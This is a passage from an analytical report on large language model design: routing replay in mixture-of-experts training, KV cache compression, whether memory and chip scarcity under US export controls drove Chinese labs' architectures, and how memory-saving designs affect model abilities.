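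Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured this on a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then ran the same text through the training program. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' output probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. One of their training runs with ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 120.

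Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts the generator used and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still calculates for itself how much weight to give each expert, so the router can keep learning. Replay reduced the gap to 0.00075, nearly the dense model's level, and slowed training by 3.45%. The record also takes up memory. V4.1-Flash chooses six experts in each of 40 layers, or 240 per token. At two bytes per choice, the record takes 480 bytes per token, over half the 890 bytes per token that the model's compressed KV cache uses.

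Replay also has a drawback, because the trainer improves a model that is using experts it would not always have selected. Zheng and colleagues found that simple training with importance weights was the most stable when the model learned only from fresh answers, but they needed replay and clipping when they made several updates from one batch.

Replay does not always help. In *Relax* (2026), it cut the mismatch by about 38%, but rewards rose the same way with and without it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, says that replay may do little in asynchronous training, where mismatch has many other causes, and leaves it off in its reference run for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. One of Ma and colleagues' own runs did not collapse without replay. It used GSPO, which weights whole answers instead of single tokens. Routing mismatch is large, but whether it ruins a run seems to depend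 on the rest of the method.

DeepSeek uses replay in its asynchronous system, joining the records from each version of the model that worked on an answer. It also wrote software for V4 that gives exactly the same result in training and serving, whatever else is in the batch. This removes one source of mismatch instead of correcting for it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) leaves the trainer's routing unchanged and uses the amount of disagreement to decide which answers to learn from. Another proposal was to train in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16 but a narrower range. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) found that the numbers in very large models overflow that range, and used replay instead.

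### Longer reasoning in the same memory

Long reasoning fills the KV cache, but it can improve a model's answers. Raising V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens. With a fixed amount of memory, a smaller cache per token leaves room for longer reasoning or more attempts at the same problem.

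*Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested this and found that models with compressed caches scored higher than ordinary ones at the same peak memory, and also at the same number of cache entries read. The method in *R-KV* (2025) discards cache entries that are unimportant or repeat others. Using it, an 8-billion-parameter model kept its full accuracy with 1,024 cached tokens on a standard mathematics test, where its answers averaged about 3,000 tokens, and with 1,536 on harder competition problems, where they averaged about 15,500. The answers to the harder problems were about five times as long but needed only 1.5 times as much cache. Reasoning text is probably easy to compress because models often restate the problem and repeat earlier steps.

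Developers can also save memory on weights. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) found that compressing the cache gave better accuracy for the same total memory, whether the weights were in 4, 8 or 16 bits. It also found that using memory for more reasoning is not always worthwhile, especially for small models, whose caches can take up more memory than their weights.

Compression can also make a model write more. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) found that some models with very small caches produced longer reasoning, which cancels part of the speedup. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better answers. *RoCoKV* (2026) observed that it was more likely to end in a wrong answer, perhaps because harder problems lead to both. Choosing which entries to discard also takes time. With *RoCoKV*'s method built into vLLM, a widely used serving program, an 8-billion-parameter model ran 1.27 times as fast on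 competition problems, a modest gain compared with the tenfold cut in cache that *R-KV* achieved on similar problems.

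## Did scarcity cause these choices?

Scarcity of HBM probably caused few of these designs, and none of the main ones. Most began in well-supplied American laboratories, which needed them because memory is slow compared with arithmetic on every AI chip, however many chips a developer owns. Scarcity may have led some Chinese developers to adopt the designs sooner or take them further, but their main shortages were of chips and fast links between chips.

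A design that saves memory is not in itself evidence of a shortage, since a developer with plenty of HBM would also like to serve more users with the same memory. Scarcity caused a design if the developer would probably not have chosen it with ample supply. It hastened a design if the developer would have adopted it anyway, but later or in a milder form. It merely favoured a design if the developer had enough other reasons to choose it.

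If scarcity caused a design choice, the design should appear after the shortage began, and developers should cite the shortage as their reason. Rivals with more chips should choose differently, and developers should change the design when the supply changes. No single sign is decisive, because a developer can adopt an old idea in response to a new shortage, and a company with plenty of chips can copy a design that a company with fewer chips needed.

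### Where the designs came from

Mixtures of experts date from 1991. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and others at Google built one into a language model. In 2021 Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion parameters, and Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence each announced mixture-of-experts models with a trillion parameters or more. The first US chip controls came in October 2022, so Chinese developers were building very large models of this kind while they could still buy any chip they could afford.

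Most of the other designs also have older versions from elsewhere.

| Design | Early version | Later example under the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts in a language model | Google, 2017 | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 |
| 8-bit floating-point training | IBM, 2018 | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 |
| Attention to selected or nearby tokens | OpenAI, 2019 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 |
| Keys and values shared between heads | Google, 2019 | DeepSeek's first model, 2023 |
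| Linear attention | Idiap, a Swiss institute, 2020 | MiniMax-M1, 2025 |
| Experts picked by a fixed hash | Facebook, 2021 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 |
| Speculative decoding | Google, 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 |
| Upper layers reading a cache made by the lower half | Microsoft and Tsinghua University, 2024 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 |
| 4-bit experts in a released model | OpenAI, August 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 |

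Memory bandwidth was nevertheless the stated motive for some of this early work. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, introduced multi-query attention because reloading keys and values made decode slow. He estimated the memory accesses per arithmetic operation in decode as roughly

n/d + 1/b

where n is the number of tokens in the context, d is the length of each token's list of numbers and b is the batch size. The first term comes from the keys and values, and the second from the weights. A larger batch shrinks only the second. If all h heads share one set of keys and values, the first term falls to about n/(dh).

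Shazeer tested this on a small translation model with eight heads, using one of Google's chips. With n at 128, d at 1,024 and 128 sentences on each of the chip's cores, the first term is 1/8 and the second is 1/128. Sharing cuts the first term to 1/64, which should make decode about five times faster if memory is the only limit. The measured time for a decode step fell twelvefold, from 47 milliseconds to 3.9. The keys and values were only eight times smaller, so something besides their size must have helped. Training time barely changed, and the model's score on a standard translation measure fell from 26.7 to 26.5.

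*GQA* (2023), also from Google, introduced grouped-query attention, the compromise that Llama 3 uses. The goal was again to reduce memory traffic, and going from one shared set to eight slowed generation only modestly. Google designs its own AI chips and faced no export controls, so slow memory clearly shaped attention there without any shortage.

Latent attention is the main exception, because DeepSeek published it in May 2024, after the controls began. But DeepSeek's H800s had the same memory as its American rivals' H100s, and the United States did not restrict HBM itself until December 2024. DeepSeek may have wanted to serve more users on too few chips.

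### What the developers say

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that they aligned each decision in V3 with hardware constraints, and they present latent attention as an answer to a memory bottleneck. The bottleneck they describe is worldwide, though. They say that models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. They say the main advantage of mixtures of experts is cheaper training.

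Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, gave a longer account in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. Asked about raising funds, he said the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He also said DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from "limited resources". By his estimate, Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, because weaker model structure and training methods doubled the amount needed and weaker data doubled it again.

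His account of latent attention has nothing to do with chips. A young researcher had summarized how attention had evolved and "just thought to design an alternative". DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Scarcity may still have played a part, because the researcher could have had the idea out of curiosity while the company thought it worth months of a team's time because its resources were limited. The interview directly supports the role of curiosity, but the role of limited resources is only an inference from it.

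DeepSeek was also better supplied than most Chinese start-ups. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was among the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 high-end chips, and Fortune (2025) reports that it began buying before the US restrictions. Liang said that staff could use the training cluster at any time without approval. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, and an outside analyst quoted by ChinaTalk guessed that the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

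The reasons given in DeepSeek's later reports change from one model to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* describes attention as a computational bottleneck at long contexts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* instead identifies HBM capacity, storage and data transfer as the constraints, and explains that earlier sparse attention had already removed much of the arithmetic. This is the most direct statement from DeepSeek that memory drove a design. It attributes the pressure on memory to agents, which build up long contexts as they work through long tasks, and does not mention export controls.

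DeepSeek has been more open about its shortage when discussing serving. At V4's launch, it said V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected limited throughput until Huawei shipped its new Ascend systems at scale in the second half of 2026.

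The prices offer a rough check. V4-Pro uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash, so charging twelve times as much for it looks like a way to ration scarce capacity. A month later DeepSeek made a 75% cut to V4-Pro's price permanent, which left it about three times as expensive as V4-Flash if V4-Flash's price stayed the same. That is close to the difference in active parameters. The cut came before the Huawei systems were due, so either better software had freed capacity or the shortage was milder than the launch price implied. Still, DeepSeek had built a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it could not serve widely, and a company designing around its own shortage would have built a smaller one.

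Ant Group's *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) is the fullest account of training without the best chips. Ant trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active, on five kinds of chip. The paper identifies the chips only by letter, but the figures for D match an H100 or H800, those for C match an A100, and those for E match an H20. The last column of the table below shows each chip's hourly price divided by its peak speed.

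| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Price per hour (yuan) | Yuan per hour for 100 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7 | 1.9 |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10 | 3.2 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.5 | 2.8 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | 3.8 |

The weaker chips fall short in arithmetic speed much more than in memory. B has a fifth more memory than D and costs a sixth as much, but it does arithmetic at only an eighth of the speed. Ant says that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on D and 5.08 million on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%. At peak speed, only A costs less than D for the same amount of arithmetic, so most of the saving probably came from A.

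A shortage of premium chips did not lead Ant to choose a mixture. Ant says that training mixtures usually relies on chips like the H100 and H800, and describes extensive work to manage without them. It used scaling laws to match the model to the available hardware, but most of its changes were to software for moving jobs between clusters, finding faults and keeping slow machines from delaying fast ones. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) makes a similar point about Tencent, arguing that Chinese laboratories overcame weaker chips such as the H20 with better training software.

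All these companies have reasons to tell a story of thrift, because it makes their engineers look clever and their prices credible. Opponents of export controls like the story too. Brookings, a US think tank, published the argument that limited computing power had forced Chinese engineers to innovate, so the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. That argument depended on DeepSeek's claims about its training costs being accurate. Liang's complaint about chip bans is also somewhat less credible because a company that wants more chips gains from making it. His story about the young researcher also flatters DeepSeek, by presenting it as a place where original ideas come from curiosity. The admission that V4-Pro was hard to serve is more convincing, because it gave customers a reason to go elsewhere.

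### What better-supplied developers built

In 2024 the contrast between Meta and DeepSeek seemed to support the scarcity explanation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, about eight times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Meta said it chose a dense model over a mixture-of-experts model to keep training stable, and having more chips made that cautious choice easier.

Even so, Meta economized on memory. Llama 3 shares keys and values between attention heads, and Meta released an 8-bit version of the largest model because the 16-bit weights, at 810 gigabytes, would not fit on a server with eight H100s. In April 2025 Meta switched to mixture-of-experts models with Llama 4. Its Maverick model has 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token, a smaller share than V3 uses. Meta had not run short of chips. It said mixture-of-experts models give better quality for a fixed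 amount of training compute.

DeepSeek's success a few months earlier may have influenced Meta, but it cannot explain Google's choice, because Google had already described Gemini 1.5 as a mixture of experts in February 2024. Google had also used multi-query attention in PaLM, a dense model from 2022. In Gemma 3 (2025), it used a sliding window in five out of every six layers to shrink the KV cache. OpenAI has never confirmed the widespread reports that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Its open gpt-oss models are mixtures that also use sliding windows, shared keys and values, and 4-bit experts. The larger one uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token.

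Some developers under the export controls built dense models. DeepSeek's first language model was dense, with 67 billion parameters, and so was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024. Scarcity didn't force either company to use a mixture-of-experts design at the time.

DeepSeek-V2 used 9% of its parameters per token in 2024, while Grok-1 and DBRX, two American mixture-of-experts models released the same year, used about a quarter. This fits the idea that scarcity pushed DeepSeek to make its model sparser. But Google's GLaM had used only 8% in 2021, so American researchers already knew that such sparse models worked.

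Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written just after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, predicted that developers outside China would adopt DeepSeek's methods and use the savings to build bigger models. Open models released since then largely fit that prediction. The spread of these methods also makes the comparison with well-supplied developers less informative after 2024, because their use of a method may show only that it works, not whether scarcity first led to it.

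### When the hardware changed

The clearest response to hardware is DeepSeek-V3's limit on how many servers a token could visit. DeepSeek introduced the limit for chips with slowed links and dropped it in V4 after redesigning how it divides the work. StepFun set the arithmetic intensity of Step-3's attention between the limits of the H800 and the H20, and Huawei chose Pangu's dimensions by simulating its own processors. In these cases, hardware affected design details such as widths and head counts more than the choice to use a mixture of experts or a particular type of attention.

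Training in 8 bits depended on newer chips, since the H100 and H800 can do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and the A100 cannot. In November 2023, a year before DeepSeek published V3, the American start-up Inflection AI said it had trained a model in 8 bits on 5,000 H100s. H800 owners short of computing time had a strong reason to use the faster arithmetic, but so did everyone else with that generation of chip.

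The evidence points more towards memory as the reason for using 4-bit weights. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) notes that H20 chips are still widely deployed, and V4's 4-bit experts save only memory on them. But DeepSeek expects a speedup on future chips, and OpenAI had already chosen 4-bit weights while it had access to the newest hardware.

The H20 is also evidence against explaining all of DeepSeek's attention designs by slow memory, because arithmetic limits V3's latent attention on that chip. DeepSeek's next design reads only selected tokens, which reduces both arithmetic and memory traffic. That would help a developer with many H20s, but it would also help anyone processing very long inputs, and DeepSeek has not said which chips prompted it. MiniMax gave up similar savings when it abandoned linear attention in 2025, while US chip controls still applied.

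DeepSeek's hyper-connections add memory traffic. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to the list of numbers that represents a token. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed in 2024, carry several such lists, like the four in V4.1-Flash. If X stands for all the lists and F for the layer, then

new X = B X + C F(A X)

A combines the lists into one input for the layer, B mixes the lists with one another, and C distributes the layer's output across the lists. The layer stays the same size, so the amount of arithmetic hardly increases.

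Repeated mixing can make training unstable. If B enlarged the numbers by 10% in each layer, 61 layers would make them more than 300 times as large. DeepSeek therefore requires that B have no negative entries and that each row and column add up to 1. Every new list is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify them. The software finds such a matrix by rescaling the columns and then the rows, 20 times over.

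*DeepSeek-V4* says that using four lists instead of one is meant to make the model stronger, but all four must then move through memory. With the improved program in V4.1-Flash, this comes to about 4 megabytes per output token if each layer mixes once and the lists go through HBM every time. The shared KV caches for a 4,000-token chat hold only 3.6 megabytes. So although DeepSeek worked hard to shrink the cache, it accepted a similar amount of traffic elsewhere to improve quality. The amount is small compared with the weights, so this is a modest counterexample, but it shows that saving memory was one aim among several.

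The worldwide HBM shortage is too recent to explain most of these designs. Memory prices rose steeply in 2026, after developers had adopted mixtures of experts, latent attention, sparse attention and 4-bit weights.

### Studies of export controls

Economists have tried to measure whether export controls lead to innovation, but they have not observed how companies design models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) come closest in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted AI papers on compression, memory use, small devices, and efficient training, fine-tuning and inference. After October 2022, China's output in areas such as compression and inference rose relative to the United States'.

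The measure is the gap between Chinese and American counts of efficiency papers in each quarter, minus the gap in the third quarter of 2022. It uses raw counts instead of shares of all AI papers. Suppose a tenth of AI papers in both countries concern efficiency. If Chinese output then doubles from 1,000 papers to 2,000 while American output stays at 1,000, the measure rises by 100, although neither country has changed its emphasis. Chinese AI research was growing quickly, which could account for much of the result.

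The timing also makes it harder to tell whether the controls caused the pattern. The data begin in 2022, so only two quarters before the baseline can show an existing trend. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls, and interest in running large language models cheaply would have risen even without them. Jin and colleagues themselves describe the pattern as an association.

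*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a better comparison group but covers an older policy. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials listed 77 product categories, then removed 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones. The first group's research spending rose by 49% and its patent applications by 41% relative to the second. Patents in unrelated technologies also rose, which suggests that firms redesigned their products as well as replacing what they could no longer buy.

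The officials considered military usefulness and the US share of exports when choosing which products to remove, so the removals were not random. Still, this is the best evidence that losing access to an input can make Chinese firms innovate.

Studies of a different sanction, the Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, found no such effect. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, compared 182 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms not on it and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that listing did not increase firms' research spending.

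The 2007 rule cut off products, while the Entity List also damaged research partnerships. Chip controls on a whole country resemble the 2007 rule more closely, so it is reasonable to expect some extra research on doing without the best chips. Patent counts can't show whether that research produced latent attention or sparser mixture-of-experts models.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, offered another explanation in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. For instance, the main components of modern neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did not prevail until 2012, after researchers had begun training them on graphics processors made for video games. Hooker also warned that as companies build chips for today's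 popular designs, exploring other designs gets more expensive.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which fit this argument well. As Shazeer noted, transformers train quickly but generate slowly. Developers chose a design that used the chips well in training, then spent years reducing its memory traffic during generation.

Latent attention fits this pattern too, since it does extra arithmetic to read fewer bytes. The H100 and H800 have the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, so an American developer had as much to gain per chip from latent attention as DeepSeek did. That shared ratio explains the method's appeal better than any shortage specific to China.

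Hooker's argument is hard to test because almost any successful design looks well suited to its hardware afterwards. One testable implication is that Chinese and American companies' designs should drift apart if the Chinese companies move to Huawei's chips and the American ones stay with NVIDIA's. So far DeepSeek has tried to avoid this, for example by choosing a number format for V4.1-Flash's indexer that runs on many kinds of chip.

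### A verdict for each design

The verdicts concern scarcity of memory unless the table names another kind.

| Design | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Merely favoured. It saves arithmetic for everyone and needs more memory capacity, though a shortage of chips may have hastened very sparse versions | High |
| V3's limit on where tokens go | Caused by scarce interconnect bandwidth | High |
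| Shared keys and values | Merely favoured. Google developed them without a shortage | High |
| Latent attention | Possibly hastened by a shortage of chips | Low |
| Sliding windows and linear attention | Merely favoured | Moderate |
| DeepSeek's selected tokens, merged tokens and shared caches | Probably hastened, along with longer contexts | Moderate |
| 8-bit training | Merely favoured. Faster arithmetic was the main reason | High |
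| 4-bit weights | Probably hastened | Moderate |
| Lookup tables in ordinary memory | Probably hastened by the price of HBM, though the tables also improve the model | Low |
| Small models for phones and laptops | Caused by the limits of the devices, not by a shortage of HBM | High |

Latent attention is the hardest case to judge. Its inventor apparently began with a technical question, DeepSeek's chips had normal memory, and the method would have been useful in any large service. Yet Google and Meta could have developed something similar and, as far as outsiders know, did not. With more chips, DeepSeek might have settled for shared keys and values, as those two companies did. Records of which projects DeepSeek funded in 2023, and why, would be better evidence than anything now public.

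The case that memory scarcity caused the later cache designs is stronger, because DeepSeek names HBM capacity as a limit and kept shrinking the cache long after it was smaller than most rivals'. But a company selling very cheap access to agents with million-token contexts would want a small cache even if it could buy as much HBM as it wanted.

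## Do memory-saving designs change what models are good at?

Some memory-saving designs do change what models are good at. Mixtures of experts recall facts about as well as dense models of the same total size, but adding experts helps reasoning much less. Attention methods that use less memory have made some models less accurate on long inputs, though sparse attention seems to lose little accuracy if the model trains with it. Storing numbers in 8 bits does almost no harm, while 4 bits can hurt performance on long inputs and in some languages. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time, because released models also differ in their training data.

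### Facts and reasoning in mixtures of experts

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, a model memorized a phone book of made-up names and numbers and was scored by the largest book it could recall with at least 90% accuracy. That size depended on total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model using 42 million parameters per token beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the second, the model had to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Making the model wider improved its performance on this task, but adding experts hardly helped.

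A counting argument explains the phone book result. There are 2ⁿ ways to attach yes-or-no labels to n inputs, so a model needs roughly n parameters to be able to store any of them. A dense model uses all those parameters for every input. A mixture can send each input to the expert that stores its label, so with K experts and a model of width m it needs only about

n/K + K × m

active parameters, where the second term is the router. For a million labels, 100 experts and a width of 100, that makes 20,000 active parameters instead of a million.

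Finding paths is different because attention must first gather the relevant connections into one list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. If the list is too short, no number of experts can recover what is missing from it. A model's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a mixture with 64 experts is only about an eighth as wide as a dense model of the same total size. The proof covers a model with one layer that answers immediately. Real models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the proof can't show how much reasoning ability they lose.

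Jelassi and colleagues then trained 20-layer models on about 65 billion tokens of general text or mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models of the same total size on factual questions, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. This comparison favors the dense models because they do far more arithmetic per token. Among models that predicted text equally well, mixtures were better at facts and about equal at reasoning.

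A developer short of chips therefore gives up little by choosing a mixture-of-experts model. A developer short of memory capacity might get better reasoning from a dense model that fills the same memory, but only if both models train on the same amount of text. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the mixture is often better when the computing budget is fixed instead.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that adding experts can make a model worse at mathematics. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As the number of experts grew, the models kept improving at predicting text and answering factual questions, but scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose and then fell. With the number of active parameters fixed, sparser models were always better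 at facts, but they were better at mathematics only when that number was small. Models trained mostly on Python code showed the same pattern on two programming tests.

Nakamura and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on school mathematics, and separately had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer.

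The decline probably occurs because each expert is trained on too little text. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. By this measure, recent large models were trained on enough text. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 22 tokens per parameter, V4-Pro on 21, V4.1-Flash on 82 (excluding its lookup tables) and MiniMax's M2 on 127. Nakamura and colleagues also expect sparser models to become the better choice as training sets grow, even for reasoning. The decline is well supported in small models, but it probably has little effect on models like these.

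The size of the experts also matters. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares two mixture-of-experts models after 500 billion training tokens, each with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. One uses 2 of 32 large experts for each token, and the other uses 8 of 128 small ones. The model with small experts scored 24.1 on MATH, compared with 19.6 for the other, but only 40.2 on MMLU, compared with 39.8. A developer can therefore improve reasoning without using more memory, although sending each token to eight experts instead of two increases traffic between chips.

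### Recall in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek tested three of its base models under the same conditions. These models had finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. The table lists each model's total parameters and scores.

| Test | V4-Flash, 284 billion | V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| MultiLoKo (local facts in 31 languages) | 42.6 | 45.5 | 50.9 |
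| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning) | 25.4 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| MATH | 57.4 | 61.1 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 85.7 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Recall of obscure facts closely follows a model's total size, which agrees with the phone book experiment. V4-Flash and V4-Pro trained on nearly the same number of tokens, and between them the SimpleQA-Verified score rises by about 10 points for each doubling of total parameters. On that trend, V4.1-Flash would score about 40 based on its 552 billion parameters without lookup tables, or about 44 based on its 748 billion with them. It scored 42.3, although it uses roughly as many parameters per token as V4-Flash.

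Its programming score, by contrast, is higher than that of a model nearly three times its size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes much of the improvement to better training data, including more recent code. The new data could also have affected recall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The change in data may also have hurt the model's MGSM score, because DeepSeek removed low-quality machine translations, which could have left less training text in some languages.

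The pattern changes after reinforcement learning and the other later training stages. DeepSeek reports a rating of 3471 for V4.1-Flash on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 3348 for V4-Pro and 3289 for V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* had already reported that V4-Flash was weaker than V4-Pro on knowledge but did about as well on reasoning if it could think for longer.

Tools may make up for some missing facts. On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4.1-Flash scored 39.1% and V4-Pro 42.7% without tools. With tools, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9% and V4-Pro 60.0%. V4.1-Flash may also have learned to use tools better, since DeepSeek put most of its effort after pretraining into building practice tasks for agents.

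V4.1-Flash still does much worse than the best closed models on some difficult tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on scientific work at the command line, it scored 31.2%, against 51.8% for Anthropic's Opus 5. DeepSeek attributes this gap to expert knowledge that only giant models have, but its own results make that doubtful, because V4-Pro scored only 12.4% and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 12.6%. Training on suitable tasks seems to matter more on this benchmark than how many facts a model can store.

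Small leads in these comparisons are weak evidence that one model is better than another. V4.1-Flash's score on DeepSWE, a programming test, ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% when only the agent software used with it changed. Its highest score is 0.2 points above Opus 5's.

### MiniMax's linear, full and sparse attention

MiniMax has switched attention designs twice since early 2025. Its Text-01 model and the reasoning model that followed, M1, combined linear and full attention, with full attention in only 10 of M1's 80 layers. MiniMax (2025) later said that during development this combination had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and the long-document test LongBench.

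At a larger scale, the model had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which combines facts from different places. Suppose page 3 of a contract names a supplier and page 90 lists every supplier's insurer. To identify the supplier's insurer, a model has to find the supplier's name on page 3 before it knows which entry to look for on page 90.

MiniMax built tests for this weakness and adjusted the design until it seemed to match full attention on them. But MiniMax had not checked whether those tests still predicted performance in bigger models or on real tasks. Neither the 2025 explanation nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives scores for the deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size.

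*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such a weakness. Its proof covers a block with one layer that can look back at the text and any number of layers that keep a fixed-size summary. To do two lookups, where the second depends on the first, the block needs a summary that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the context length. This holds even if the layer that looks back reads only a few selected tokens. The paper proposes letting that layer search its cache several times in a row. The proof doesn't show that real models must fail, because they have many layers with full attention and can do one lookup in each.

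For M2, released in October 2025, MiniMax returned to full attention in all 62 layers. If each head has 128 numbers, as is common, M2's cache takes 253,952 bytes per token, about six times as much as the cache for M1's ten full-attention layers. MiniMax had also tried adding sliding windows to some layers of full-attention models and continuing pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table compares one of the resulting models with a full-attention model.

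| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Several lookups in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating Kalamang into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translating English into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Fixing software (after fine-tuning) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
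| Telecom customer service (after fine-tuning) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Retail customer service (after fine-tuning) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

Kalamang is a language spoken by very few people in Indonesia, and the model has to learn it from material in its input. A developer who ran only MMLU, MATH and the 32,000-token test would have seen no difference. The results after fine-tuning are less clear, and Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes the whole comparison as "more nuanced than a simple win for full attention". The two customer service tests gave opposite results, which suggests that chance played a large part. The losses at 128,000 tokens and in translation are too large to dismiss as chance.

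The experiment added sliding windows to an existing model, which may be harder than training with them from the start. MiniMax believes that some heads learn early in training to fetch information from anywhere in the text, and that later training can hardly change them. Gemma 3 and gpt-oss were designed with sliding windows, so the M2 results are weak evidence about them. Besides quality, MiniMax was concerned that software for more efficient attention was less mature and made it harder to reuse caches between requests.

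In 2026 MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. M3 divides the context into blocks and reads only those that an indexer selects. Like DeepSeek-V3.2, it doesn't save memory capacity this way.

In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens in total. One used full attention, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The model that used sparse attention almost from the start scored higher than the full-attention model on school mathematics (77.7 against 76.2) and on retrieval from 32,000 tokens (77.5 against 75.0), but slightly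 lower on BBH (66.6 against 67.7). Attending to less of the text is unlikely to make a model better, so chance probably explains much of these gaps. The model that switched did a little worse in some areas, scoring 73.7 on school mathematics.

After another 140 billion tokens of training on long texts, the converted model nearly matched full attention at 128,000 tokens. It scored 45.93 overall on one collection of long-context tests, against 46.53 for full attention, and 72.12 on another, against 72.00. It scored 2.1 points lower on retrieving and ranking documents, and 1.0 lower on following a chain of variable assignments, the closest to a multi-hop test in the comparison. Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work. Their models were about a quarter of M3's size, and MiniMax's trouble with linear attention became obvious only at larger scale.

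### Opposing results from Moonshot and DeepSeek

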